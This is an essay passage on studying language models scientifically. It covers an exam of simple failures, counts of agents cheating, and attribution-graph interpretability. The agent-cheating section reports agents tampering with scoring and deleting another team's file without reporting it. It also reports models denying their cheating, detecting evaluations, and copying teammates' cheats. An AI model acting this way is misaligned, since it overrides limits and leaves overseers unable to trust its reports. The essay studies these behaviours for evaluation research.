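People eventually traced glitch tokens to a single cause. Many other failures of language models are harder to explain, but a catalogue of them can at least show where they cluster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google started such a catalogue from widely shared posts on X and Reddit of new models getting elementary things wrong. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, sorted the questions into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new ones for each skill.

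A question qualified only if five models, given four tries each, produced at least one wrong answer. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that an advanced model's failure would be shocking. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

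The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When these five had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

Random errors alone would explain some of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the models have a weakness that the single-try score hid. It is still the more useful number for anyone who plans to leave a model unsupervised, since a 3% error rate means 30 mistakes in every 1,000 answers.

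Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That figure depends partly on how many visual questions the exam contains, so it isn't an error rate for vision. But Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) also suggests that models have trouble with images. On its 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. A single mistake about coffee mugs could have many causes, but repeated mistakes of the same kind give researchers a good reason to investigate how models process images.

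The exam cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its makers picked questions that models had failed, and partly for their shock value. A single error in the panel's 20 tries was also enough for a question to qualify. If each of the five models on the panel would get a question right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Questions that models nearly always answer correctly could therefore get in easily, which helps explain why the leading models score so well on an exam built from failures. Comparisons between models are sounder, since they all answer the same questions.

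Google is offering the public $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail at. Rojas (2026) describes the three-week competition in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This large-scale search for glitches should produce a longer list of failures without showing how common they are.

Such lists also go out of date. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, used to advertise that people with a high-school education beat every model they had tested. The nine people in their sample averaged 83.7%. The claim is now crossed out on their website. A naturalist's description of a beetle can stay accurate for centuries, but a description of a language model may stay accurate for only a few months after the public loses interest in the model. Published questions can go out of date even faster, because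 they can end up in the training data of later models. Kelly and colleagues have released only about a fifth of theirs.

### Counting how often agents cheat

Many models now work as agents that carry out multi-step tasks by editing files or running programs, and they sometimes cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* catalogues 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of them severe. According to the site, nobody has verified these events. Even if they were all true, they wouldn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. People are also more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did its job.

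The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, avoids this problem by counting every run. Gray Swan gives each agent the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which it cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and never reported the deletion.

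Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, for example, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

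These rates also come from only the 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and other tests give very different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that on the institute's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Unlike an ethologist studying an animal, a researcher can ask a model afterwards what it did. But the models often failed to admit that they had cheated.

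What people find probably also depends on how closely they look. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites two earlier audits of a cybersecurity test that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. His own study of 22 models, which audited 1,518 runs individually, found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The studies covered different models and counted different things, so better detection doesn't explain the whole gap. Instructions also affected how often models cheated. The harshest warning against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning increased cheating in four models.

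Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats. Efroni therefore plants opportunities to cheat and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. This makes the count of cheats more dependable, though the program may miss cheats that an agent invents.

A model may also act differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reported increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

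Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. Rahwan and colleagues had warned that the behaviour of individual machines may be hard to understand until someone studies them in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A company that had tested such an agent only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, the experiments are better evidence of a cause than a catalogue of incidents could be. They also partly answer Holme, because methods from the behavioural sciences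 did carry over to AI agents.

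## Interpretability research described as biology

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings, and some of them describe this work as biology too.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the comparison in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. In the article *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues wrote that microscopes had made cell biology possible by letting people see cells. They hoped that tools for looking inside neural networks would do something similar, and suggested studying a network empirically, much as a biologist studies an organism. In a short note the following year, Olah argued that this was easier than neuroscience because a researcher can record from every neuron in an artificial network and see every connection.

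Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) justify the comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by noting that evolution produces extremely intricate mechanisms from simple basic principles. Engineers likewise train language models with fairly simple algorithms and end up with complicated mechanisms that nobody designed.

Anthropic called the work "AI biology" in its summary for general readers. In early 2026, TechSpot covered an MIT Technology Review report on a "small but growing group" of researchers who study language models as biologists might study unfamiliar organisms. They observe the models' behaviour, trace internal signals and map which regions do what.

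### How to trace one answer

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other language models, it processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a set of neurons, units that each output a number and together process the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so knowing that one is active explains little.

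To get around this, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons' output. It contains 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often link to a recognisable concept. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The researchers label each feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

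The transcoder copies the neurons imperfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested one on a smaller model with 18 layers. When the transcoder replaced the neurons, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, though the test left out easy ones. When researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without trying to explain them. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

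The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output of a model, and of how they influenced each other. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. Adding up all the arrows that point to a feature gives its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

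Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and three inputs. A "Texas" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8, and a "Dallas" feature contributes 0.3. The total is 2.6, so "say Austin" is active. Without "Texas", the total would be 1.1 and "say Austin" would be inactive. Researchers can use this sort of arithmetic to predict what will happen if they suppress a feature.

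A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may still remain, so they group related features by hand.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They choose their labels and groups before seeing the results.

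### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Its answer to this one prompt can't show which happened, because both would produce "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The shortcut appears as arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

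When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude, it named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represent California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

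This is good evidence for the two-step route, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the memorised link. The researchers also needed a stronger intervention for some swaps where the new place wasn't a US state, which suggests that the mechanism is partly specific to states.

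### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming lines. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line. Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

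These features also affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any token other than the line break, so it probably did not just make Claude more likely to say a word regardless of position.

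Still, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Claude doesn't always plan its rhymes or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

Their study of addition is more relevant to the behavioural tests. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude runs two calculations in parallel. One gives a rough total of 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and that skill is separate from the ability to add. A researcher who relied on Claude's explanation would therefore have been wrong about how it calculated the sum.

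### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much of Claude's everyday behaviour anyone can explain.

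Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how Claude had recognised that 1945 was right. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

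The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To find out why Claude invents an answer, a researcher would have to know why those features were inactive, and an ordinary graph doesn't show them. In other cases, error nodes hide the cause of a response. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

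The features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. "Say 'during'" is a label for a group of more specialised features, which larger transcoders split even more finely.

Lindsey and colleagues are therefore cautious about using the method to check whether a model is safe. They say that looking for a dangerous mechanism and finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed it.

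### Fieldwork and laboratory work

Much of this resembles what Arbesman recommends. The researchers work through one case at a time and accept partial accounts. Like him, they prefer to observe before they theorise, and they want a tool that makes few assumptions so that they can find things they did not expect. They also defend description as a stage in science, arguing that it has led to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

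Anthropic's researchers can observe and control their subject more fully than a field biologist can. They can read every number inside Claude, repeat a run with at most small rounding differences, and alter one group of features while leaving the rest alone. A field biologist cannot record everything that happens in a forest or repeat a day with one species missing. The Sacramento experiment is closer to switching off a gene in a laboratory fly than to watching flies in the wild.

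Some neuroscientists now use AI models in much this way. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes treating them as organisms that researchers can "perturb and evolve" to learn about the brain. In one technique, called brain-tuning, researchers adjust a language model until its internal activity more closely matches recordings from people's brains. Anthropic, by contrast, studies models to understand the models themselves.

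The laboratory comparison also has weak points. Only Anthropic and people it gives access can examine Claude like this, so most outsiders have to study models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can have all the numbers and still not understand them. A transcoder also replaces what it is used to study with an approximate copy, which a microscope doesn't do.

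Interpretability research also still needs fieldwork, because an attribution graph explains only one answer to one prompt. To learn how often Claude uses the same mechanism in ordinary conversations, researchers have to sample those conversations, using the behavioural methods that Rahwan and colleagues wanted.

### Newer tools and results

Researchers have since applied attribution graphs to other models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts them to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts pictures as well as text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit from each graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion adjustable numbers, and finds that planning emerges as they get larger. This supports the rhyme result, but what is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku may be false of a smaller model.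 Once the transcoders are trained, computing a graph now takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the largest.

Anthropic's researchers have also built a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which needs no transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers calculate how a small change in those numbers affects the words the model produces, now or later, and average the result over a thousand prompts. They can then translate the numbers at any point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

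In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

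The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates it by contrasting the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture without her awareness with an image that pops into her head, which she can describe and reason about. The researchers found a similar division in Claude. They split its representation of each concept into the part the lens can read, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

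These experiments support the main lesson of the Dallas example, that models can go through intermediate steps that never appear in their answers. Anthropic also invited outside comments from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and one of the commentators, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

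A more awkward result for the 2025 method comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined the neurons of a Qwen model with 35 billion adjustable numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on strong neuron activity. Automated research agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. From a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. In a harder test, the descriptions were good enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from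 removing a neuron.

Cammarata worked with Olah on *Zoom In*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now thinks they misread one of its main examples, in which a network seemed to store its representation of cars in neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, which became a leading reason for building stand-ins such as transcoders. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the car information supposedly stored there. He also thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew by branching. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would baffle anyone who hadn't seen the earlier stages, so the example is a good argument for studying how a network develops, as Tinbergen did with animals.

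If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid relying on a stand-in that works differently from the original model. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis, and neither he nor Tigges and colleagues have shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons were readable without transcoders. Their work casts more doubt on the need for transcoders than on the Dallas result, which the researchers tested in Claude itself.

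### Doubts about interpretation

A 2016 article in Nautilus, *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, reported that some researchers considered interpretation impossible, even with new tools that resembled a biologist's. The Dallas experiment is a counterexample to the strongest version of this view. Lindsey and colleagues come close to agreeing with a weaker version, that any explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave out much of what matters. Their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

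Researchers can also find explanations that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The result appeared because their analysis, a standard one, made too many comparisons without correcting for chance. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose numbers are random and which have learned nothing. One of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, is closely related to the transcoder.

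Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and say how uncertain they are. The Sacramento swap meets this standard fairly well, because the researchers named an alternative, memorisation, that could not easily explain their result. A feature label based on reading a few passages meets it much less well. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features even for addition, where they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

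Two of the leading teams have given up full explanation as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Both teams now work more like doctors with a patient than like anatomists, though neither said that full understanding is impossible.

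### The case for physics

The physicist Surya Ganguli thinks a science of AI needs general theory. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, Ganguli (2026) points out that a network in training resembles a cooling material. Both consist of billions of interacting parts, which settle into states of low energy in the material and low error in the network. Physicists already have mathematics for such systems, and using it to study AI is a good example of physics thinking.

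He uses it to explain why training works at all. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error, like a ball rolling downhill, and it would get stuck in a high valley, where the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that all of them rose would be 1 in 4 with two directions and about 1 in 10³⁰ with a hundred. A network has billions, so there is nearly always a way down until the error is already low. Real directions aren't independent, and the full theory is more careful, but the argument applies to a huge range of networks and requires no knowledge of what any particular neuron does.

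For the same reason, it cannot explain why Claude says "Austin". Scaling laws, another success that Ganguli credits to physical thinking, cannot explain this either. They predict how a network's average error falls with more data and computing power, but a model can improve on average and still get an easy question about coffee mugs wrong.

Ganguli acknowledges that more is needed. He borrows a test from Richard Feynman, who thought that people understand a physical system when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For AI, Ganguli proposes a hierarchy of approximations, from detailed to simple. He says understanding will mean being able to move between these levels and see which parts of a circuit matter for which behaviour.

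Lindsey and colleagues do a little of this already. Somebody who has seen the Dallas graph can predict "Sacramento" without working through Claude's calculations, which passes Feynman's test for one prompt. They also make a coarser approximation when they group hundreds of features under a heading like "Texas", but they do this by hand, without a theory of which details they can safely ignore. Ganguli's programme might eventually supply one, but he doesn't yet have a theory that would have predicted the "rabbit" features at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found those features by looking, and had expected improvisation instead.
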